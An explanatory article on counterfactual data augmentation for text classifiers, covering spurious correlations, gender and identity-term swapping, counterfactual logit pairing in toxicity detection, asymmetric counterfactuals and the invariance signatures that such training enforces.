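# Counterfactual data augmentation for text classifiers

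## Spurious correlations and the two kinds of counterfactual text

Counterfactual data augmentation trains text classifiers on edited copies of their training texts as well as the originals. A text classifier gives each text one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a film review. Classifiers often learn to rely on words that accompany a label in the training data but have nothing to do with what the label means. The edited copies are meant to break that association. Some change a property that should not affect the label and keep the label the same, while others change just enough of the text to make a different label correct.

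### How a text classifier learns

A two-label classifier computes a number called the logit for each text and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s). A logit of zero gives 50%, a large positive logit gives nearly 100%, and a large negative one gives nearly 0%. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) reports a toxicity classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. The corresponding logits are about +3.9 and −3.9.

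Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to make the training loss small. For one example, the loss ℓ compares the prediction f(x) with the right label y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the right label, so a confident mistake gives a much larger loss than a hesitant one. The training loss is the average over all n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). This average does not depend on why a word predicts a label. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) points out that a classifier trained this way exploits whatever correlations hold across the pooled data, including those that will not hold anywhere else.

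Developers usually test a classifier on held-out texts from the same source as the training data. Its accuracy on texts from a different source or population, called out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, can be much lower. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Jonny's movies are great", which is positive because of the word "great". A classifier may also learn to associate "Jonny" with the positive label, and then misclassify "Cathy's movies are great" as negative. "Jonny" is a spurious feature, a property of the text that predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. "Great" is a robust feature, because its relation to the label stays the same when the data change.

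### Where spurious correlations come from

A 2022 survey by Feder, Keith and colleagues, *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, explains the problem with an example from medicine. A research centre pools patient records from several hospitals to train a classifier that detects a diagnosis. The hospitals differ in how often they see the condition and in how their staff write. One hospital might specialise in the condition and open every record with the same boilerplate. The boilerplate then predicts the diagnosis because it identifies the hospital. The classifier learns to rely on it, although the boilerplate is useless for telling sick from healthy patients within any one hospital. Accuracy therefore falls at hospitals outside the training set.

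Here X is the text, Y is the label and Z is the hospital. According to the survey, a spurious correlation requires that Z is informative about both X and Y in the training data, and that the dependence between Z and Y is not guaranteed to hold in general.

Without the second condition, the definition would be too broad. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) count as spurious any attribute whose presence shifts the probability of a label in the training data, which would include "great". Feder and colleagues use causation to decide what is spurious. The weight of the word "boring" may vary by domain, counting more against a book than against a kitchen appliance, but they do not call it spurious because it bears directly on the label.

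Real records give similar results to the invented ones. In *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) combined notes on pain patients at one medical centre with notes on intensive-care patients from another source. Annotators had found drug abuse in 41.1% of the pain notes and 19.8% of the intensive-care notes. They trained a simple classifier on a mixture with a similar imbalance, then varied the imbalance in the test data. The harm was real but modest, with the classifier's score ranging from 0.95 down to 0.87, where 1 is perfect. The score was lowest when the positive cases came mainly from the source that had supplied few of them in training. A version that took account of the source stayed between 0.90 and 0.94.

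A drop in a classifier's score at a new hospital does not by itself show that a spurious feature caused it. In *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models*, a model fine-tuned on records from Bern scored 0.92 there and 0.88 on American discharge summaries. Bern's documentation habits may explain some of that gap, but so may any other difference between the two sets of records.

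A correlation in the data does not prove that a classifier uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They removed suspected cues from the sentences while preserving the correct answer, and checked whether the prediction changed. The language model BERT depended on 9 of 10 candidate cues, and the related model RoBERTa on 6. On sentiment classification, the same procedure found no cue that the models used. Whether a spurious correlation does harm therefore depends on the classifier and the task as well as the data.

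### Two counterfactuals and two tests

The experiment just described compares a text, called the seed example, with an edited copy that differs in one chosen respect. Together they form a counterfactual pair. Feder and colleagues distinguish two kinds of pair.

A confounder counterfactual, written X(Z = z̃), is the text as it would have read if the irrelevant property Z had taken another value z̃ and the label had stayed the same. In the medical example, it is the record that a different hospital would have written about the same patient with the same diagnosis. A label counterfactual, written X(Y = ỹ), is the text as it would have read if the label had been ỹ and every other influence on the text had stayed the same. In the medical example, the diagnosis changes but the hospital and its boilerplate do not. Archives contain only the original texts, since each patient has one diagnosis and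 one record of it, so a person or a program has to write the counterfactuals.

Each kind of counterfactual has a corresponding test. An invariance test uses X(Z = z̃) and checks that the prediction does not change. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, ran one on a language model reading discharge summaries. They switched a single gender word, left all the clinical evidence unchanged, and asked about 16 diseases for which gender should not affect the diagnosis. The answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, and changed most often for hypertension.

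A sensitivity test uses X(Y = ỹ), ideally the smallest edit that makes another label true, and checks that the prediction changes with it. In an example from *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), the premise places students inside a lecture hall, so the hypothesis "Students are indoors" follows. An editor changed the hypothesis to put the students on a soccer field, which contradicts the premise. A classifier that uses only spurious features must fail such a test, because those features are the same in both versions, so it gives both the same label and gets one wrong. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) extends the idea from pairs to small groups of similar texts, and counts a classifier as consistent only if it labels every text in the group correctly.

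Invariance tests and sensitivity tests detect different failures, so neither can replace the other. A classifier that labels every text "negative" passes all invariance tests but is useless. A classifier that passes sensitivity tests may still change its prediction when only the patient's gender changes.

### What "confounder" means, and which way causation runs

In the strict sense, a confounder is a variable that influences both a supposed cause and effect. Ding and colleagues give the example of age, which raises the risk of both chronic kidney disease and death, and so distorts estimates of how much the disease increases mortality. Feder and colleagues use the word more loosely. They write that the hospital "acts like a confounder", but their causal diagram has no arrow from the hospital to the diagnosis. The two are only correlated, and both affect the text.

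Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, distinguish two ways Z and Y can become correlated without either causing the other. The first is an unseen common cause. If people who review books are more cheerful than people who review clothes, and also more generous with "helpful" votes, positive sentiment will correlate with helpfulness, with product type as the confounder. The second is selection. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and horror films attract that many only when they are excellent, genre will predict the score within the dataset even though the two are unrelated outside it. The imbalance in Ding and colleagues' notes is probably a case of selection, since they attribute it to how the two sites sampled their records rather than to how common drug abuse was at each.

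Grunenwald and colleagues add a further mechanism, in which the label itself generates the irrelevant feature. They planted spurious features in three datasets by each of the three mechanisms, then reversed the correlation at test time. Compared with a method designed to discard unstable features, ordinary training did 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points better on data like the training data and 6.9 to 58.1 points worse after the reversal. Which method did better did not depend on the mechanism. This partly justifies the loose use of "confounder" in the phrase "confounder counterfactual", where it covers any irrelevant property that is correlated with the label in the training data, however the correlation arose.

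It matters whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, suggest asking which came first when the data were collected. A reviewer has an opinion and then writes the review, so sentiment causes the text. Readers vote on whether a review is helpful after it is written, so the text causes the label. For some tasks, the direction depends on how the labels are collected. If writers declare their intent before writing, the intent causes the text, but if other people read the text and annotate its intent, the text causes the label.

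The causal direction between text and label affects what a label counterfactual can mean. When the label causes the text, X(Y = ỹ) can be read literally, since a reviewer who had liked the film would have written a different review. When the text causes the label, as when readers vote on a review, changing the votes would not change the review. A "label counterfactual" must then be a different text that would have received the other label. The causal direction also determines which statistical pattern an invariant classifier should show in ordinary data.

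### From testing to training

Edited texts written for a test can also be used for training. Feder and colleagues write that when the edits change a confounding factor Z, it can help to add a term to the training objective that penalises the classifier for giving different predictions on the original and edited texts. When the edits change the label Y, they write, training on the edited texts can improve out-of-distribution generalisation and reduce noise sensitivity, which is how much predictions or accuracy change when words that should not matter are altered at random. They claim only that these methods can help, and they don't specify there what the penalty improves. Elsewhere in the survey, they expect classifiers that are invariant to Z to do better, in some cases, on data where Z and Y are related differently than in the training set.

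For example, a dataset might contain 100 reviews of horror films, 80 of them negative, and 100 reviews of romances, 20 of them negative. A classifier that uses only genre, labeling horror negative and romance positive, would be right on 160 of the 200 reviews, or 80%.

An editor could make one copy of every review and change either its genre or its sentiment. For the 80 negative horror reviews, changing only the genre produces 80 negative romance reviews, while changing only the sentiment produces 80 positive horror reviews.

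| Reviews | Originals | Copies with genre swapped | Copies with sentiment flipped | Originals plus either set of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror, negative | 80 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Horror, positive | 20 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Romance, negative | 20 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Romance, positive | 80 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

The two approaches produce different texts, but either way each genre ends up with 100 negative and 100 positive reviews, so the genre-only classifier is right half the time.

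Before anyone can swap the genre in a review, someone has to identify genre as a spurious feature. Every other spurious feature stays correlated with the label, because the edited copy keeps both. Kaushik and colleagues found that simple classifiers trained on film reviews had learned to treat "romantic" as a positive sign and "horror" as a negative one. An analyst might have guessed those two, but few would have listed "minutes", "script" and "effort", which the classifiers also treated as negative.

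Flipping the sentiment requires no list of spurious words, because whatever the editor leaves unchanged then appears equally often with each label. Kaushik and colleagues commissioned flipped reviews from crowd workers and added them to the originals. In the combined data, neither the genre words nor the spurious words no one could have guessed still predicted sentiment. The method does require an editor who can find the parts of the text that carry the sentiment and change only those.

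The two kinds of pair also allow different training objectives. A horror review and its romance counterpart have the same correct label, so training can reasonably penalise any difference between the two predictions. The same penalty would be a mistake for a negative review and its positive counterpart, because their predictions should differ.

### The datasets

Most of the experiments on these methods draw on a handful of public collections:

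- IMDb: 50,000 film reviews, divided equally between training and testing, with positive or negative sentiment as the label.
- SNLI: pairs of sentences for natural language inference, with the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral.
- MNLI: the same task across several genres of writing. Its annotators wrote sentences to fit a label they had been given, and hypotheses containing a word such as "not" are much more likely to be contradictions.
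- Yelp reviews: customers' reviews of businesses, which serve mainly as OOD test data for classifiers trained on IMDb.
- Amazon reviews: product reviews with star ratings and helpfulness votes, so that the same texts can supply a label that causes the text or one that the text causes.
- Wikipedia comments: 160,000 comments that human raters marked as toxic or non-toxic.

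## Penalising different predictions when an irrelevant property changes

### Gender swapping

Researchers made some of the first confounder counterfactuals for training by swapping gendered words. In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) studied coreference resolution, the task of deciding which words in a text refer to the same person. In "The doctor ran because she is late", a system should link "she" to the doctor as readily as it would link "he". They proposed adding a copy of every training text with its gendered words swapped and the right answer unchanged, and called this counterfactual data augmentation. It reduced the average difference between one system's scores for male and female versions of a sentence by 66%, with no loss of accuracy.

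Swapping gendered words correctly is difficult because "her" becomes "him" in some sentences and "his" in others, and "Queen Elizabeth" cannot become "King Elizabeth". Lu and colleagues therefore did not swap gendered words that referred to a named person. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, pointed out that this exception can make the bias worse. If a text describes Tom as a powerful executive and then calls him "he", the copy is identical to the original, and the association between "he" and "executive" now appears twice. They swapped first names too, pairing each male name with a female name of similar frequency. They also swapped the words in a random half of the documents instead of duplicating them all, because duplication gives almost every word an even count, which no natural text has.

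Swapping gender takes more work in languages with grammatical gender. In Spanish, changing "el ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled) to "la ingeniera alemana es muy experta" means changing four words. In *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (2019), Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues built a program that changes one noun, infers which other words must agree with it, and gives them new endings. Across four languages, it reduced stereotyping in language models by an average factor of 2.5 without making the text less grammatical. Gender swapping is still in use, and *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a two-sided version, which trains on both the originals and the swapped copies, from a one-sided version, which trains only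 on the copies.

These methods all change the training texts but not the training loss. The alternative is to directly compare the model's predictions for the two texts in a pair and penalise any difference.

### Three ways to make a classifier ignore identity terms

Garg and colleagues had a toxicity classifier that scored "Some people are gay" at 98% and "Some people are straight" at 2%. They compared three methods, which all start from a list of identity terms such as "gay", "straight", "Jewish" and "Muslim".

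Blindness replaces every listed term with the same placeholder, so the classifier's input shows that a comment mentions some identity but not which one. Its predictions for a pair cannot differ, because it receives identical input for both. This guarantees counterfactual invariance, meaning that the prediction stays the same whatever value the irrelevant property takes, but only for swaps of single listed terms. For example, the classifier can still distinguish "Christians go to church" from "Jews go to temple" by their last words.

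Augmentation adds copies of the training comments with the identity terms swapped, and gives each copy the label of its seed example.

Counterfactual logit pairing keeps the ordinary training loss and adds a consistency penalty. If g(x) is the logit for text x and x̃ is a copy with its identity terms swapped, the training objective is

(1/n) Σ [ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ · |g(xᵢ) − g(x̃ᵢ)| ]

λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the ordinary loss. In principle, the penalty averages over every possible swap. To save computation, Garg and colleagues sampled one counterfactual per text, replacing each identity term with another chosen at random from the list. A text with no listed term has no counterfactual, so it adds no penalty.

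Augmentation encourages agreement only indirectly. If the classifier fits both the original and the copy perfectly, the two predictions must agree, since the labels do. But classifiers rarely fit perfectly, and the augmented loss does not depend on how the remaining error is divided between the two. For a non-toxic pair, predictions of 0.30 and 0.02 give almost the same total cross-entropy as 0.17 and 0.17. The consistency penalty separates these cases because it is zero only when the logits are equal.

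The penalty also contains no label. It pulls the two logits together, and the ordinary loss determines where they meet.

### The penalty on one pair of sentences

The logits of "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight", about +3.89 and −3.89, differ by 7.78, so the penalty is 7.78λ. The classifier gave the first sentence's correct label, "not toxic", a probability of 0.02, so the cross-entropy for that sentence is −ln(0.02), or 3.91. With λ = 0.05 the penalty is 0.39, a tenth of the cross-entropy. With λ = 5 it is 38.9, ten times the cross-entropy.

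After training with λ = 5, both sentences scored 0.14. The penalty for the pair is then zero, and the cross-entropy of the first sentence has fallen from 3.91 to 0.15. The second sentence pays a small price, since its cross-entropy has risen from 0.02 to 0.15. Garg and colleagues reported scores for five versions of the sentence, which differ only in the last word:

| Method | "gay" | "straight" | "Jewish" | "Muslim" | "Christian" |
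|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Blindness | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Blindness made the first four scores equal, but all of them were incorrectly above 0.5. The placeholder on its own scored 0.54, probably because identity terms are common in toxic comments and the placeholder picked up their association with toxicity. "Christian" was not on the training list, so blindness did not replace it. Augmentation improved most of the scores but left "gay" at 0.82.

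Feder and colleagues cite this method in their survey but write the penalty as |f(X(Z = z)) − f(X(Z = z̃))|, the difference between two predictions. If f is a probability, the penalty is 0.96λ for this pair instead of 7.78λ, and it can't exceed λ for any pair. The penalties differ more in how strongly they correct a confident mistake. The sigmoid is nearly flat where the probability is 0.98, so a small change in the logit barely changes the probability. With the same λ, the gradient with respect to that logit is therefore about 50 times as large for a penalty on logits as for a penalty on probabilities.

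The logit version also has a disadvantage, because it penalises some differences that would never affect a decision. For example, scores of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009 in probability but by 2.3 in logits. Garg and colleagues trained on logits but measured success using probabilities.

The slopes also suggest how large λ needs to be. Moving a logit by one unit changes the cross-entropy by less than one, however wrong the prediction is, while reducing the difference in logits by one unit lowers the penalty by λ. If a classifier could set each comment's logit separately, the total loss would therefore always be lowest with no difference in logits when λ is 1 or more. Real classifiers share parameters across all comments, so this is only a guide, but it agrees with what Garg and colleagues found.

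### What the experiment found

Garg and colleagues trained convolutional networks, a type of neural network that detects short patterns of words, on the 160,000 Wikipedia comments. They used 35 of 50 identity terms in training, all single words, and held out 12 others to test whether the effect would carry over to them. They used the remaining three terms, which had two words each, only for evaluation. They trained each model ten times and averaged the results.

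Their main measure was the prediction gap, the average absolute difference in predicted probability between a comment and its swapped versions. They computed it on short comments from a different internet forum, where identity terms were more common. They also measured group fairness, which compares error rates between groups. The true positive rate is the share of toxic comments that the classifier labels toxic, and the true negative rate is the share of non-toxic comments that it labels non-toxic. For each rate, they averaged the difference in that rate across all pairs of identity terms.

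| Method | Prediction gap, non-toxic, training terms | Prediction gap, non-toxic, held-out terms | Prediction gap, toxic, training terms | Difference in true negative rates | Difference in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.241 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.155 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
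| Penalty, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.165 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

On non-toxic comments, the penalty with λ = 1 nearly eliminated the gap for the terms on the training list, while augmentation reduced it by less than a tenth. On non-toxic sentences built from templates, augmentation widened the gap from 0.180 to 0.226.

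The penalty had much less effect on terms it had not covered. Even with λ = 5, the gap for these held-out terms fell only from 0.091 to 0.076. The classifier had mostly learned to ignore 35 particular words, not identity in general, so a developer who uses this method needs a good list of terms.

Overall AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. But this was on the Wikipedia test set, where identity terms are rarer, so large changes on the few comments that contain them could leave AUC almost unchanged. On comments with identity terms, the methods that closed the prediction gap recognised more of the non-toxic comments but missed more of the toxic ones.

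Group fairness showed the same trade-off. With λ = 1, the difference in true negative rates between groups halved, while the difference in true positive rates grew by about a quarter. The weak penalty, λ = 0.05, slightly reduced both differences but closed only half of the prediction gap. The experiment did not test whether the penalty helps when the association between identity and toxicity changes.

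### Asymmetric counterfactuals

The penalty assumes that swapping an identity term never changes the right label. Garg and colleagues give "That's so gay" as a counterexample. It is arguably toxic because people use it as an insult, while "That's so straight" is not. A pair like this, where the swap changes the right label, is an asymmetric counterfactual. Stereotypes produce more of them, since a claim that is a familiar slur against one group may only sound odd about another.

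Suppose the training data consisted of just these two comments, correctly labelled toxic and non-toxic, and the penalty treated each as the other's counterfactual. With λ = 0.05, the predictions that minimise the objective are 0.90 and 0.10, which are still good. From λ = 0.25 upward, both are 0.50, so the classifier can no longer tell the insult from the harmless sentence.

In the experiment, the prediction gap on toxic comments, where asymmetric pairs are likely to be more common, fell from 0.241 to 0.010 with λ = 1. Some of that gap should have remained. Garg and colleagues then examined the toxic comments that contained identity terms and that the ordinary classifier and the one trained with λ = 5 classified differently. The penalty had introduced 83 errors and corrected 20. One author judged that 27 of the 83 newly misclassified comments had an asymmetric counterfactual, and that none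 of the 20 corrected ones did.

So asymmetry accounts for about a third of the lost true positives. The other 56 comments would, in that author's judgement, have been just as toxic about another group. They were probably lost because the penalty lowered the scores of identity terms in general. After training, a single identity term scored 0.12 on average. A toxic comment that had only just passed the 0.5 threshold because it contained such a term would then fall below it. If that is right, a lower threshold might recover some of these comments, but it would not restore the distinction between "That's so gay" and "That's so straight".

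Garg and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments. They reasoned that a harmless comment usually stays harmless when the identity changes, while a toxic one may be toxic because of the group it attacks. The rule has exceptions, and they mention that changing "black power" to "white power" makes the phrase far more likely to be toxic.

The restriction failed for a different reason. With λ = 1, the gap on toxic comments still fell to 0.029, although the penalty was never applied to toxic comments. A classifier represents each word by a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is the same wherever the word appears. The easiest way for it to treat "gay" and "straight" alike in non-toxic comments is to make their embeddings alike, which also makes the words hard to tell apart in toxic comments. The average similarity between identity terms' embeddings,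 where 1 means that they point in the same direction, was 0.25 after ordinary training, 0.87 with the full penalty at λ = 5, and 0.81 with the restricted penalty at the same λ.

### Choosing which pairs should agree

Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, kept the logit penalty but applied it only to swaps that GPT-2 rated at least as likely as the original sentence. A sentence linking Muslims to terrorism usually becomes less likely when it names another group, so the penalty doesn't apply to that pair. The method is designed to use the stereotypes GPT-2 learned from its training text to detect stereotyped sentences.

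They trained BERT-based classifiers on posts from the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. On Gab, the penalty restricted to non-hateful posts reduced the F1 score, which combines the share of hateful posts found with the share of flagged posts that were hateful, from 73.3 to 70.0. With the likelihood filter, the score stayed at 73.3. On Stormfront, the filtered version scored 82.0, compared with 78.5 for ordinary training. The filter also reduced the difference in logits on neutral template sentences more than the other versions.

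The evidence that the filter picks the right pairs is weaker. When annotators, who also wrote the study, chose which of two swaps better preserved a sentence, they agreed with the filter 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On stereotyped sentences, the difference in logits on Gab fell from 2.22 to 0.75, almost the same as with the non-hateful-only penalty. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues count that as an improvement. But if the aim is to preserve the differences between asymmetric pairs, it looks like the problem Garg and colleagues ran into, where the penalty also affected pairs it wasn't applied to.

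A more basic question is whether identical treatment is the right goal. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness sometimes requires a model to distinguish between groups. One of their examples is that calling a Muslim a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one. They found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models were based on identical treatment, and that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at recognising differences that matter. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) questions whether poor results on tests of difference awareness show that models lack the ability, and suggests that models may instead be answering an easier question in place of the hard one.

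Even when both versions of a comment deserve the same label, a penalty on logits can erase a difference in severity that moderators would want to keep, because it equalises the scores as well as the labels. Wang and colleagues note that moderators often have to decide how far to escalate a case, not only whether to remove a post.

### Recent work on toxicity and hate speech

Augmentation without a penalty can have a much larger effect than it had for Garg and colleagues. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) started with 2,649 Dutch posts that mentioned a social group and generated between 15,000 and 49,000 swapped copies, depending on the method. They tested the classifiers on short templates such as "hug [identity term]" and "destroy [identity term]". The gap fell from 0.36 to 0.011 or less on the non-toxic templates, but rose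 from 0.11 to between 0.20 and 0.32 on the toxic ones.

Bauer and colleagues call the rise counterintuitive and suspect that unrealistic copies introduced new biases. Their other results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the classifier had become less likely to flag posts of any kind. On ordinary test posts, the share of offensive posts it caught fell from 91% to about 80%, while the share of acceptable posts it classified correctly rose from 72% to more than 80%. A classifier with this tendency would flag almost none of the non-toxic templates, whatever group they named, but would flag the toxic ones for some groups and not for others. Differences between groups in how often the classifier flagged posts did shrink, from 0.38 to between 0.06 and 0.18.

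The same trade-off appears without counterfactual pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava applied a different debiasing method to a large set of online comments and divided the results by identity group and toxicity. For all eight groups, accuracy was higher on non-toxic comments and lower on toxic ones than with the alternative. The trade-off seems to come from weakening the link between identity and toxicity by any means, not from the penalty in particular.

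Large language models now often do this kind of classification from a written prompt, and they sometimes make the opposite error, missing hateful statements about a particular group. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four of them on 421 templates, each filled in with seven different groups. All four were more than 95% accurate, with hateful and non-hateful texts weighted equally. But changing only the group changed the verdict on 0.9% to 10.5% of the hateful templates, depending on the model. Two models missed hateful statements about women more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. In their explanations, the models tended to describe the statements about women as personal dislike. They treated "women like you" as a remark about one person, but the same phrase about trans people as an attack on a group.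 Adding a definition of hate speech that named sex as a protected characteristic did not remove this difference.

In these templates, the right label is the same for every group, so penalising different predictions would be appropriate. But a rule that avoids asymmetric pairs by limiting the penalty to non-toxic texts would exclude all of these pairs, because they are hateful.

*Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) treats the style of a hateful message as irrelevant. Its method flips the style inside the classifier's internal representation instead of rewriting the message, which would mean generating more hateful text. It then penalises the squared difference between the outputs for the original and flipped styles. This avoids awkward edits, but it depends on the representation separating style from content.

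Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, extended the idea from classifiers to models that write open-ended answers. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. They labelled a pair "invariant" if the answers should match, "dependent" if the right answer needs the demographic information, and "agnostic" if matching or different answers would both be acceptable. They applied the penalty only to invariant pairs. When they trained on a mixture of all three types, the quality of answers to dependent prompts did not fall.

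The version closest to logit pairing penalised differences between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts. It did well on multiple-choice tests of bias but much worse on free-form answers, where the model inserted short demographic phrases into otherwise similar text. The version that did best on free-form answers compared the quality scores of whole answers, after swapping the demographic words so that both sets answered the same prompt. All the versions slowed the growth of bias during training, but none prevented it.

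## What invariance to a confounder secures on new data

Edited texts and consistency penalties can both make a classifier ignore an irrelevant property Z, such as a film's genre. The case for expecting better results on new data runs as follows:

1. The classifier's predictions depend only on the part of the text that Z does not affect.
2. The new data differ from the training data only in how Z and the label go together.
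3. The unaffected part of the text therefore predicts the label as well as it did before.
4. So the classifier's accuracy stays the same.
5. An ordinary classifier relies on Z, so its accuracy falls when the association between Z and the label weakens or reverses.

In the earlier set of 200 invented film reviews, genre alone predicts the sentiment of 80%. Suppose that the wording of the opinion, which genre does not affect, predicts 75%, and that the errors of the two clues are independent. The most accurate rule follows genre whenever the clues disagree, and is right 80% of the time. If the association between genre and sentiment reverses in new data, that rule is right only 20% of the time, while a classifier that uses only the wording is right 75% of the time on both sets. Ignoring genre therefore lowers accuracy by 5 points on the original data, and raises it only where genre predicts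 fewer than 75% of the labels.

### Counterfactual invariance and its signatures

Veitch and colleagues call a classifier f counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for every pair of values z and z′, where X(z) is short for X(Z = z). Ordinary data cannot confirm this, because each text exists in only one version. But an invariant classifier can use only the part of the text that Z does not affect, and this has a consequence that ordinary data do show, which they call a signature.

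When the label causes the text, an invariant classifier has the signature f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, meaning its predictions are independent of Z among texts with the same label. In the film example, horror reviews contain more complaints than romance reviews only because a larger share of horror reviews are negative, so complaints should be equally common in negative reviews of both genres. An invariant classifier should therefore label the same share of negative reviews positive in each genre.

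When the text causes the label, and Z and the label share a common cause, the signature of invariance is f(X) ⊥ Z, without conditioning on the label. For example, the label could be a review's helpfulness votes and Z its sentiment, with product type as the common cause. If sentiment does not affect how detailed a review is, favourable and unfavourable reviews are equally detailed on average, so a classifier that judges by detail should label the same share of each as helpful.

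There is an exception when the text causes the label but the association comes from selection, for instance because a dataset leaves out unfavourable reviews with few votes. The signature is then again f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, provided the association is purely spurious. An association is purely spurious if, once Z is known, the part of the text that Z does not affect is as informative about the label as the whole text.

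Both signatures also appear in fairness research. Independence given the label is equalised odds, which requires true positive and true negative rates to be the same across groups. Garg and colleagues compared these two rates. Outright independence is demographic parity.

### What the wrong signature does

The two signatures usually conflict. In the invented reviews, 80 of the 100 horror reviews and 20 of the 100 romance reviews are negative. A perfect classifier labels 20 horror reviews and 80 romance reviews positive, which satisfies the right signature and violates the other one. To satisfy outright independence, it would have to label the same number positive in each genre, for example like this:

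| Reviews labelled positive | Horror | Romance |
|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 30 of 80 | 0 of 20 |
| Positive reviews | 20 of 20 | 50 of 80 |
| All reviews | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

Accuracy falls from 100% to 70%. The classifier also now depends on genre, since it has a 37.5% chance of labelling a negative review positive if the film is horror and no chance if it is a romance. A classifier that doesn't use genre can satisfy outright independence here only if it ignores sentiment too.

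The opposite mistake, enforcing independence given the label, is also harmful because it can push a classifier away from a rule that is already invariant. Suppose that 100 favourable reviews are all of books, 100 unfavourable reviews are all of clothes, and half of each group are detailed. Book buyers find all of the detailed reviews and half of the others helpful. Clothes buyers find half of the detailed reviews and none of the others helpful. A classifier that labels exactly the detailed reviews helpful ignores sentiment. Yet among the reviews that readers found helpful, it labels 50 of the 75 favourable ones and all 25 of the unfavourable ones helpful, so its predictions are not independent of sentiment given the label.

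### Enforcing a signature without edited texts

The logit penalty compares two versions of one text. Veitch and colleagues instead compare the predictions for different groups of real texts, so they need a record of Z for each training text but no edited copies. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. It uses a kernel k(a, b), a similarity score that is highest when a and b are equal and falls as they move apart. If a and a′ are predictions for two texts from one group, and b and b′ are predictions for two texts from the other, then

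MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2·E[k(a, b)]

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the average similarity within the groups minus the average similarity between them. With the Gaussian kernel they used, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Predictions of 0.2 and 0.8 in one genre and 0.5 and 0.5 in the other have the same average but a positive MMD.

The training objective is the cross-entropy plus λ times a penalty. The marginal penalty, used to enforce unconditional independence, is the MMD between all texts with Z = 0 and all texts with Z = 1. The conditional penalty, used to enforce independence given the label, is the sum of two such MMDs, one among texts with Y = 0 and one among texts with Y = 1. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) enforced independences from the causal graph in a similar way and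 found that this also helps a classifier learn from limited data.

### Why a signature does not establish invariance

A signature is necessary but not sufficient for invariance, because it describes groups of texts rather than each individual text. For example, a classifier could label half of the horror reviews and half of the romance reviews positive, yet change its answer whenever a review's genre changed.

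Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, calculated how large this gap can be. Suppose a two-label classifier gives the negative label to the same share p of texts at every value of Z, so its predictions are unconditionally independent of Z. The share of texts whose label would stay the same if Z changed can be anywhere from 0% to 100% if p is 0.5, and from 60% to 100% if p is 0.2. Observed data cannot narrow these ranges. Fawkes and Evans also prove that, in general, no set of independence conditions guarantees any minimum degree of invariance.

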